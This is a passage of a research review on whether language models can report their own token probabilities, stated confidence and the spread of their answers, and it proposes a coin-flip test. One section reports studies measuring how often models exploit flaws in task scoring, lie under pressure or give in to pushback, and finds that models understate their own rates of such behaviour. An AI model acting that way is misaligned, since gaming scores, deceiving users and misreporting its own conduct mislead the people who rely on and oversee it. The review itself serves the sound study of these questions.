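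These tests could miss a faint read-out. Suppose a model's answers reflect its own direct preferences plus a lot of unrelated noise, so that the answers and preferences have a correlation of 0.15. If a sibling's direct preferences correlate at 0.95 with the model's, the model's answers will correlate with the sibling's preferences at 0.15 × 0.95, or about 0.143. The model's own preferences would then predict its answers better by only 0.007, which is about the size of the differences in the table. The regression would show no effect, because in this example the correlation depends only on how similar the models are.

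A strong read-out would be much easier to detect, because the model's answers would agree closely with its own probabilities. The low kappa and low correlations are therefore better evidence against one than the missing advantage over siblings. Together, these results show that a model's answers are a poor guide to its string probabilities, and that they predict its own probabilities no better than they predict a near-copy's.

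A preference between two sentences or words also contains much less information than a distribution. A model could correctly identify which of two words it is more likely to write without being able to give the odds, which might be 70 to 30 or a million to one, and these experiments did not test whether models can state percentages. The models all date from 2024, and Song, Hu and Mahowald accept that larger, closed models might do better.

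### Models judging their own temperature

Researchers disagree about how demanding a test of introspection should be. Comşa and Shanahan (2025) proposed a "lightweight" definition, under which a model introspects if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the description. In their example, a model wrote a sentence about elephants and then correctly judged from the sentence whether its sampling temperature was high or low.

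Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, argue that this definition is too broad. If someone's temperature is taken while they sleep and they are later shown the thermometer, they can correctly say that they have a fever. The fever caused the reading and the reading caused the answer, but anyone else could have read the thermometer. Song and colleagues propose that a model introspects only if its way of finding out about its internal state is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

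They then repeated the elephant test with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Gemini Flash models at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. The prompt asked for a sentence, a factual sentence or a "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (video game creatures). Every model nearly always judged its temperature high after writing a crazy sentence and low after a factual one, whatever the real setting. Three of the four also judged it high more often when the sentence was about an imaginary creature.

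In a second test, each model read sentences that it or another model had written and judged whether the temperature had been low (0.5 or below) or high (1.5 or above). The models did no better than chance, and they were no better at judging their own temperature straight after writing than at judging another model's.

This clearly demonstrates how a model can work out an answer about itself from its own text, but it is a weak test of access to token probabilities. Temperature is set outside the network, so even a model that could read its logits perfectly would have to infer the temperature from the tokens the decoder had already picked.

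Singh and colleagues set an even higher standard. They argue that privileged access is necessary for introspection but not sufficient, because a simple mechanism could produce accurate reports. For example, a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity passes a threshold would often be right without representing the model's own state. This objection matters less for the describe–sample gap, because a user who wants to know how often a model will answer A needs an accurate number, whether or not the mechanism that produces it counts as introspection.

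### Stated confidence and the signals inside the network

Many more studies compare internal signals with stated confidence. Stated confidence is about whether an answer is correct, not how likely the model is to output it, but these studies can still show whether the number a model writes reflects its internal information about uncertainty.

*On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared stated confidence with a confidence score computed from the token probabilities of multiple-choice answers. The two were close on average, but their correlation across individual questions was weak in most cases and sometimes negative.

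*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) stresses that when stated confidence is compared with token probability, both must refer to the same answer. If the model gives a wrong answer and a researcher takes the token probability of the reference answer, the comparison is between the model's confidence in one answer and its probability for another.

Token probabilities can contain information that stated confidence lacks. In Cacioli's trivia test of Gemma 3 4B, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554 before the extra training. The entropy of the model's token probabilities at the start of the answer scored 0.701. A probe, a simple statistical model that Cacioli trained on the network's internal activity, scored up to 0.837.

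Miao and Ungar looked for the reason in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*. They sampled 50 answers to each question from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They then trained one probe to predict the share of correct answers from the model's internal activity, and another to predict the confidence the model would state. Each probe is a weighted sum of the activity, so its weights define a direction in the space of possible activity patterns.

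Both probes worked, but their directions were almost at right angles. The cosine similarity between them (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) stayed below 0.04 at every layer of Qwen2.5-7B. Single directions can be misleading, so Miao and Ungar also removed ten directions related to accuracy from the model's activity. The confidence probe kept at least 96% of its predictive power. Stated confidence therefore seems to use very little of the information that best predicts accuracy.

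The relation also depended on the prompt. When the model only rated its confidence, the directions that separated high from low confidence were weakly aligned with those that separated high from low accuracy, with a cosine of up to 0.26. When it also had to solve the problem in the same reply, the two were largely opposed, with a cosine as low as −0.63.

Miao and Ungar conclude that models have information about their own accuracy but don't express it in their stated confidence. To support this, they used the accuracy probe to set a target for each question, then shifted the network's activity along the confidence direction until the stated confidence matched the target. In Mistral-7B, this reduced expected calibration error on mathematics problems from 35.1 to 3.3 percentage points. The result shows that the accuracy signal is usable, but the researchers needed an answer key to find it.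 A probe can also extract information that the network itself never uses.

The accuracy signal is also distinct from token probability. In the same experiment, the token probability of the model's answer was a far worse estimate of accuracy than its stated confidence, with calibration errors of 68 to 75 points, compared with 15 to 36 for stated confidence. A model that stated its token probabilities as its confidence would have described its own outputs more accurately but been less well calibrated.

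There is better evidence that stated confidence draws on some internal assessment of the answer. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) altered the activity inside Gemma 3 27B at one token at a time. Altering it at the line break just after the answer changed the confidence the model later stated, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. At the token where the model was about to write its confidence, the effect was strongest in layers 30 to 35. The assessment therefore seems to form at the end of the answer and then move to later tokens.

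They also copied the activity at the line break from a question with low confidence into one with high confidence. This lowered the stated confidence even though the text of the question and answer was unchanged, which is good evidence that the model reads out an internal signal rather than relying only on the text. But that signal is more than the probability of the answer's tokens. The stored activity predicted stated confidence beyond what token log-probabilities could explain, and altering the activity at the position that produces the first answer token had no effect.

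### Training a model to report its token probabilities

Ordinary training never shows a model its own token probabilities, so it has little opportunity to learn to report them. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, tested whether a model can learn this if the training includes the right answers. The main model was LFM2.5-8B-A1B, which is small and open. After an ordinary exchange, the model had to answer a question about its prediction at one token of the earlier text, such as what probability it had given to the token that came next.

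Training changes a model's probabilities, so answers recorded in advance would soon be out of date. Geiping therefore took each correct answer from the same computation that the training step used. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after training. The lookup column shows how often a program would be right by always giving the most common answer for the same token and question.

| Question about an earlier token | Chance | Lookup | Trained model |
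|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely next token, other than the actual one | under 0.01 | 14.1 | 67.9 |
| Token at a given rank, such as third most likely | under 0.01 | 9.1 | 38.2 |
| Entropy of the prediction | 5.6 | 21.8 | 53.8 |
| Probability of the actual next token | 1.0 | 26.3 | 36.1 |

The trained model beat the lookup on every question, and when its predictions had changed during training, it mostly reported the current ones. It was much better at naming likely tokens than at giving a probability, which is the ability a model needs to state its own sampling frequencies. When giving probabilities, it beat the lookup by only about 10 percentage points.

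A model could still score well by working out the prediction again from the text instead of reading its internal state. Distinguishing the two requires a case where the internal state changes but the text doesn't. Geiping found a naturally occurring case in routing, the step where some networks choose which of their sub-networks will process a token. When two sub-networks are almost tied, tiny rounding differences can change the choice between runs. On such tokens, a model trained to report its routing usually named one of the two tied sub-networks, but could only guess which one it had used.

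## Whether models can predict the spread of their own answers

A token probability describes one step of a reply, while a user who calls a model many times sees whole answers. A model might be unable to report its token probabilities and still predict correctly that it usually answers "Paris" and occasionally "Marseille". Researchers can test this by asking a model how often it would give each answer to a prompt, then comparing its prediction with many independent answers to the same prompt.

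### Scoring a written summary of possible answers

In *SelfReflect*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarize in words the answers they might give to a factual question. For "What is the main city of France?", a good summary might be that the model is 75% sure the answer is Paris, but it could also be Toulouse or Marseille.

A summary in words is harder to score than a percentage. The researchers, most of them at Apple, reasoned that a perfect summary would tell a reader as much about the model's next answer as a large set of its real answers would. They tested this by hiding words:

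1. They drew 50 independent answers to a question from the model.
2. They asked the same model for a summary of its possible answers.
3. They drew 50 more answers and hid one word at a time, skipping very common words.
4. Another model, the judge, guessed each hidden word twice, once after reading the summary and once after reading the first 50 answers.
5. They measured the distance between the judge's two sets of probabilities and averaged it over words, answers and 1,000 questions from each of three question sets.

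In symbols, the score is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[W_1\big(p_J(b_i \mid q, s, b_{-i}),\; p_J(b_i \mid q, a_{1:50}, b_{-i})\big)\right]$$

where *p_J* is the judge's distribution over the hidden word *b_i*, *b*₋ᵢ is the rest of that answer, *q* is the question, *s* is the summary, *a* stands for the 50 sampled answers, and *W*₁ is the Wasserstein distance. A lower score is better. In the paper's illustration, the hidden word is the surname of the first Australian prime minister. The judge gives "Barton" a probability of 78% after reading the sampled answers and 70% after reading the summary, so the summary has lost a little information.

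The score was better for good summaries than for bad ones in 98.8% of test pairs. Complete summaries scored better than accurate ones that left out some possibilities in 93.2% of pairs. When two summaries listed the same options, the one with the right percentages scored better in 80.1% of pairs, so the score is sensitive to probabilities as well as to the list of answers. It is less reliable for single questions. On multiple-choice questions, where the researchers could compute the true distance, the rank correlation between the score and that distance was 0.65 for single questions and 1.00 for averages over the whole set.

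### How well models summarized themselves

The scores mean little without a baseline, so Kirchhof and colleagues compared each summary with the model's single most likely answer. The table multiplies the scores by 1,000. The last three models are reasoning models, which reasoned before writing each summary.

| Model | Single answer | Direct summary | Summary after reasoning | Summary of 20 sampled answers |
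|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Phi 4 14B | 92 | 92 | 93 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |
| Qwen3 32B | 93 | – | 96 | 85 |
| QwQ 32B | 96 | – | 105 | 90 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | 96 | – | 108 | 90 |

Most models wrote summaries that described their own answers no better than a single answer did, and reasoning usually made the summaries worse. Three models with 8 billion parameters or fewer wrote summaries that beat the single answer, but only by one or two points.

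The summaries were much better when the researchers drew 10 or 20 answers from the model and put them in the prompt, so the models can summarize their answers faithfully when they can see them. On a subset of the questions, Qwen2.5 72B's summaries of its sampled answers scored 88, slightly better than the 90 people scored on the same task (lower is better). But a model needs no special access to itself to do this, since any other model could read the same answers.

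The single answer is a harder baseline to beat than it may seem. Qwen2.5 72B gave the same answer every time to half of the questions, and for those questions the single answer is the best possible summary. A model that knew this would mention alternatives only when its answers really varied. Kirchhof and colleagues checked whether Qwen2.5 72B did so in the summaries it wrote after reasoning:

| | Summary gives one answer | Summary gives several |
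|---|---|---|
| Sampled answers agree | 18% | 36% |
| Sampled answers differ | 7% | 39% |

The paper describes the model's summaries as nearly independent of the actual spread of its answers, but the percentages show a weak relation. The summary gave several answers for 85% of the questions on which the model's answers differed and for 67% of those on which they agreed, and Cohen's kappa is about 0.17.

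The wording of the request may account for part of this failure. The direct prompt asked for a summary of all possible answers, and a model could reasonably respond by listing plausible answers, including some it would never give. The correct answer appeared in 74.1% of the summaries written after reasoning and in 71.3% of the single answers, so the extra possibilities sometimes included a correct answer that the single answer missed. As with questions about grammar, a model can give a sensible reply about the subject that describes its own output poorly.

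The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 10,000 good summaries that it had written from its own sampled answers. Its scores improved on the training questions but not on new questions from the same set, which suggests that it memorized the summaries. Geiping had more success training a model to report its token predictions, but the questions in that work were about text already in the prompt.

### Models trained to predict their own replies

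Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) got a more positive result with simpler questions in *Looking Inward*. They gave a model a hypothetical prompt and asked about one property of the reply it would give, such as its second character. They fine-tuned the model on correct answers to such questions, then fine-tuned a different model on the same facts about the first one. The first model predicted its own behaviour on new tasks better than the second model did, which suggests that it used more than the facts in the training data.

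A model usually predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on that behaviour did. Llama 3 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, after training on Llama's behaviour, predicted it correctly 31.8% of the time. This advantage appeared on simple tasks but not on the more complex ones tested.

They also tested whether the predictions matched the spread of the model's behaviour. If the second character of a model's reply is "a" in 70% of calls, a well-matched model should predict "a" with a probability of 70%. Although the training had used only the most likely behaviour, the average difference between predicted and actual probabilities fell from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points. For the other model trained on the same facts, the difference was 21.3 points.

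Binder and colleagues provide the best evidence so far that a model's predictions can follow the spread of its own answers. They compared how often a model would predict that its reply had a given property with how often its replies would have that property. However, both were sampling distributions, and the model never wrote a percentage.

They suggest self-simulation as a possible mechanism, in which the model internally computes the reply it would give and then reads off the property. In that case the spread of the predictions would follow automatically. If *p(y)* is the probability of reply *y*, the probability of predicting "a" is

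$$P(\text{predict "a"}) = \sum_{y\,:\,\text{second character is "a"}} p(y)$$

which is exactly the share of replies that have "a" in second place. No part of the network would have to represent the figure of 70%. A user could recover the spread by asking for a prediction many times, but sending the original prompt many times would give the same information more directly.

Song, Hu and Mahowald also apply their objection about similarity to this result. Models such as Llama and GPT-4o are very different, so comparing a model with a near-copy of itself would be fairer.

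*Looking Inward* gives a partial answer. After researchers used further training to change a model's behaviour, the model still predicted itself accurately. It can't have been relying on the facts it had learned earlier, because some of them were no longer true. But a near-copy with the same training might have predicted the new behaviour just as well.

A reader of *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, an online post about the work, raised a related objection, that a reply and a prediction of that reply come from very similar processes. The research team agreed that this is quite possible and pointed to self-simulation. They added that the result was not guaranteed, because it is easy to find tasks on which models have no advantage in predicting themselves. This is a fair argument that the finding was surprising, but it does not address the differences between the models.

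### Predicting rates of behaviour

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked each model to predict how often it would show behaviours such as giving in to pushback, exploiting flaws in a task's scoring, and lying under pressure. They used nine evaluations, each with several conditions. In the pushback test, for example, each condition was a school or university subject, and the rate was how often the model abandoned a correct answer when a user disagreed. The researchers computed the correlation between predicted and measured rates across conditions.

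The study tested twelve model set-ups, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with and without reasoning. To check whether a prediction was about the model itself, it also asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general" and collected predictions from other models.

| Information given | Model's prediction about itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16, same question about AI agents in general |
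| The model's measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 | 0.28, a separate model given the same rates |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28, same question about AI agents in general |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.35, average of other models' predictions about themselves |

More information improved the predictions, but none of these comparisons showed that models had an advantage in predicting their own behaviour. The average of other models' measured rates was more accurate than any of these predictions, with a correlation of 0.53. The models' predictions also matched their own behaviour only slightly better than they matched other models' behaviour (0.27 against 0.25).

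These results would be uninteresting if all models behaved alike, since there would then be nothing particular for a model to know about itself. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the share of reliable variation that belongs to the individual model as

$$1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

where *r*_pool is the correlation between the model's rates and the average of the other models' rates, and *c* is the highest correlation that noise in the measurements allows. With values of 0.6 and 0.9, for example, the share would be 56%. It was about 4% for which school subjects a model finds hard, where models largely agree, and as high as 97% for some tests of how models follow company policy while using tools. On those tests there was plenty for a model to know about itself, and its predictions captured little of it.

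The failure was not total, because predictions based on the exact questions still had a correlation of 0.12 with the model's own rates after the researchers accounted for the average behaviour of other models. The researchers caution that a model could achieve this correlation by reading the questions well, without any knowledge of itself.

Models' answers shifted consistently when the question was about the model itself rather than AI in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models that saw only a description rated themselves 0.15 lower than AI agents in general. A user who asks a model how often it would misbehave is therefore likely to get an answer that is too low.

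These rates are averages over many questions, so a rate of 40% does not mean that the answer to any single question varies. The study is therefore better evidence about whether models can predict their general tendencies than about whether they can predict the spread of repeated answers to one prompt.

Blandfort and Pawar's explanation implies that a model's ability to predict a property of a single reply could differ from its ability to predict a rate across many situations. On their account, the network computes the property while it processes the prompt, so training could in principle connect this computation to a report, but no single computation contains the rate. A coin flip should then be especially easy to predict, because the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" are both present when the model is about to answer, though this holds only if it answers without reasoning first.

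Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on their own measured behaviour. Self-prediction improved for the kind of question used in training, but the improvement did not transfer broadly to other evaluations. The training also changed the models' behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it.

### Predicting a decision before reasoning

Naphade and colleagues' positive findings come from Introspect-Bench, a set of four tasks. In one, a model predicts a particular word of its own reply. In two others, it infers what produced a text or a set of clues. Only the fourth, on ethical dilemmas, concerns a probability distribution.

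The researchers generated 750 dilemmas with two options each and kept the 196 on which three judge models disagreed most. For each dilemma, they collected three distributions from the model under test:

- *p*, its probabilities for A and B after detailed reasoning, averaged over ten runs
- *p*′, its prediction, made without reasoning, of the probabilities it would give after reasoning
- *p**, its immediate probabilities for A and B, with no mention of later reasoning

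They compared these with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

If KL(*p*‖*p*′) is smaller than KL(*p*‖*p**), the model's prediction is closer than its immediate view to its considered view. Suppose a model choosing between A and B gives A 90% immediately, predicts that it will give A 60% after reasoning, and then gives it 70%. KL(*p*‖*p*′) is about 0.02 and KL(*p*‖*p**) is about 0.15, so the prediction is closer. Naphade and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's predictions had a much lower average divergence than its immediate views. They conclude that models have latent access to their behaviour over a long stretch of reasoning.

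The task compares stated probabilities with each other, so it does not support a conclusion about the model's actual choices. The prompt for *p* instructs the model to reason and then "output your final probabilities". The researchers averaged these probabilities and did not count how often the model chose A. They also requested written probabilities for *p*′ and *p**.

The difference could reverse the result. Suppose the model in the example states 70% after reasoning but picks A every time it is asked to choose, as GPT-4o did with the 70/30 target. Measured against those choices, the prediction of 60% has a divergence of ln(1/0.6), or 0.51, and the immediate answer of 90% has a divergence of 0.11, so the immediate answer would predict the model's choices better.

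The match between statements has another possible explanation. In Qwen3-32B, asking for a prediction made the network spread its attention over more of the prompt. Transferring this attention pattern to the immediate answer reproduced 23.9% of the change in the model's preference between A and B. The researchers suggest that the wider attention leads to a more careful analysis of the dilemma, similar to what happens when the model reasons in writing. If so, the prediction may be closer to the reasoned answer because the model has analysed the dilemma more carefully, rather than because it has anticipated its own behaviour. Asking the model what a careful adviser would conclude would help separate these explanations.

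In a smaller experiment, Naphade and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to begin its replies to particular questions with randomly assigned words. When asked what its first word would be, the model often answered correctly without further training. But that prompt contained the original question, and the researchers restricted the model's output to the 50 assigned words. The model may simply have produced the word it had learned to associate with the original question.

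### Asking for a percentage and then counting

None of these studies compares how often a model says it would give each answer to a request for a random choice with how often it actually does, though two other studies come close.

*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) measures how often six models choose each of two actions when the prompt gives the probabilities. When told to choose both actions equally often and answer immediately, Qwen3.8 picked the action whose probability the prompt stated 66.5% of the time, Gemma 4 75.2% and Nemotron 81.0%. Reasoning made the choices more deterministic. The models did not have to predict these frequencies, so the experiment tests how closely they follow a given distribution, not whether they can predict their own answers.

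When the same study offered the models a randomizing tool, the three frontier models used it for every decision where the prompt gave the probabilities, and the three open models used it for almost every one. This is only weak evidence of self-knowledge, because a model might use the tool either because it expected its own choices to be biased or because it treated an available tool as part of the instructions.

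*Self-CTRL* (2026) describes a training method that does compare a model's stated probabilities with its own output. The model learns to simulate 100 named coins, each with its own hidden bias. One prompt asks it to write a series of flips of a particular coin, and another asks for that coin's bias. The score is the log-probability of the flips under the stated bias. With *h* heads and *t* tails and a stated bias *b*, this is

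$$h\ln b + t\ln(1-b)$$

For seven heads and three tails, the score is highest when the stated bias *b* is 0.7 (−6.11, compared with −6.93 when *b* is 0.5), so it rewards an accurate report. But if training can change the flips as well as the report, a model could also improve its score by making its behaviour more predictable. A coin that always lands heads, with a stated bias of 1, scores 0, which is the maximum.

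According to *Self-CTRL*, earlier work with a similar method found that models could make qualitative judgements about coins they had learned but struggled to state the exact bias. In these tests, the model lists all its flips in one reply, so the results do not show whether it can predict its answers in separate calls.

A direct test would need little more than the sampling experiments already use. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's coin flips came up heads in 85% of calls, which gives a convenient example:

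1. Choose a request for which the target and the model's actual frequencies are clearly different. If the model sampled perfectly, a prediction of 50% heads could come from the target or from knowledge of its own behaviour.
2. In separate calls, show the model the exact prompt and settings and ask how many of 200 independent replies would be heads. Repeat the question and average the predictions.
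3. Send the prompt 200 times and count. At 85% heads, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points.
4. Ask a near-copy of the model to predict the same frequencies, and ask the model itself what AI models in general would do.

There are four possible outcomes:

| Result | Example, with 85% heads in the draws | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction matches the target | Model predicts 50% | It describes what the request calls for, and its report gives no sign of its bias |
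| The prediction matches the draws, but outside predictions are as good | Model and near-copy both predict 85% | General knowledge or shared training is enough to explain the accuracy |
| The prediction matches the draws better than any outside prediction | Model predicts 85%, near-copy predicts 60% | Evidence of privileged access to its own frequencies |
| The prediction matches neither | Model predicts 30% | It has no usable estimate of its own frequencies, or a mistaken idea of how it behaves |

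Testing with one coin could not support any of these conclusions, because a model could guess correctly by luck. The test should cover many requests on which similar models behave differently. The equal-choice results for Qwen3.8, Gemma 4 and Nemotron suggest that such differences are easy to find, even with the same prompt. A 70/30 target is less useful because most models nearly always give the more probable answer, so a model could predict their draws from that rule alone.

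Favourite numbers would also be useful for testing whether models can predict their own answers. GPT-4o prefers 42, but it could guess this without knowing anything about itself because 42 is a familiar cultural reference. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that it would always choose 47, that would be harder to explain without self-knowledge, unless its training data included reports of the habit. Researchers could rule out that possibility by training a model towards a new, arbitrary favourite and checking whether its prediction changes without any training on predictions.

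Giving a percentage is also harder than answering the questions in Binder and colleagues' experiment. A model could correctly predict its most likely answer by internally simulating one coin flip and getting "heads". To say "85%", it would have to simulate many flips or read the probability from its own internal activity. Running the test with and without written reasoning would help distinguish these two methods, since a model that reasons in writing can produce trial flips and count them.
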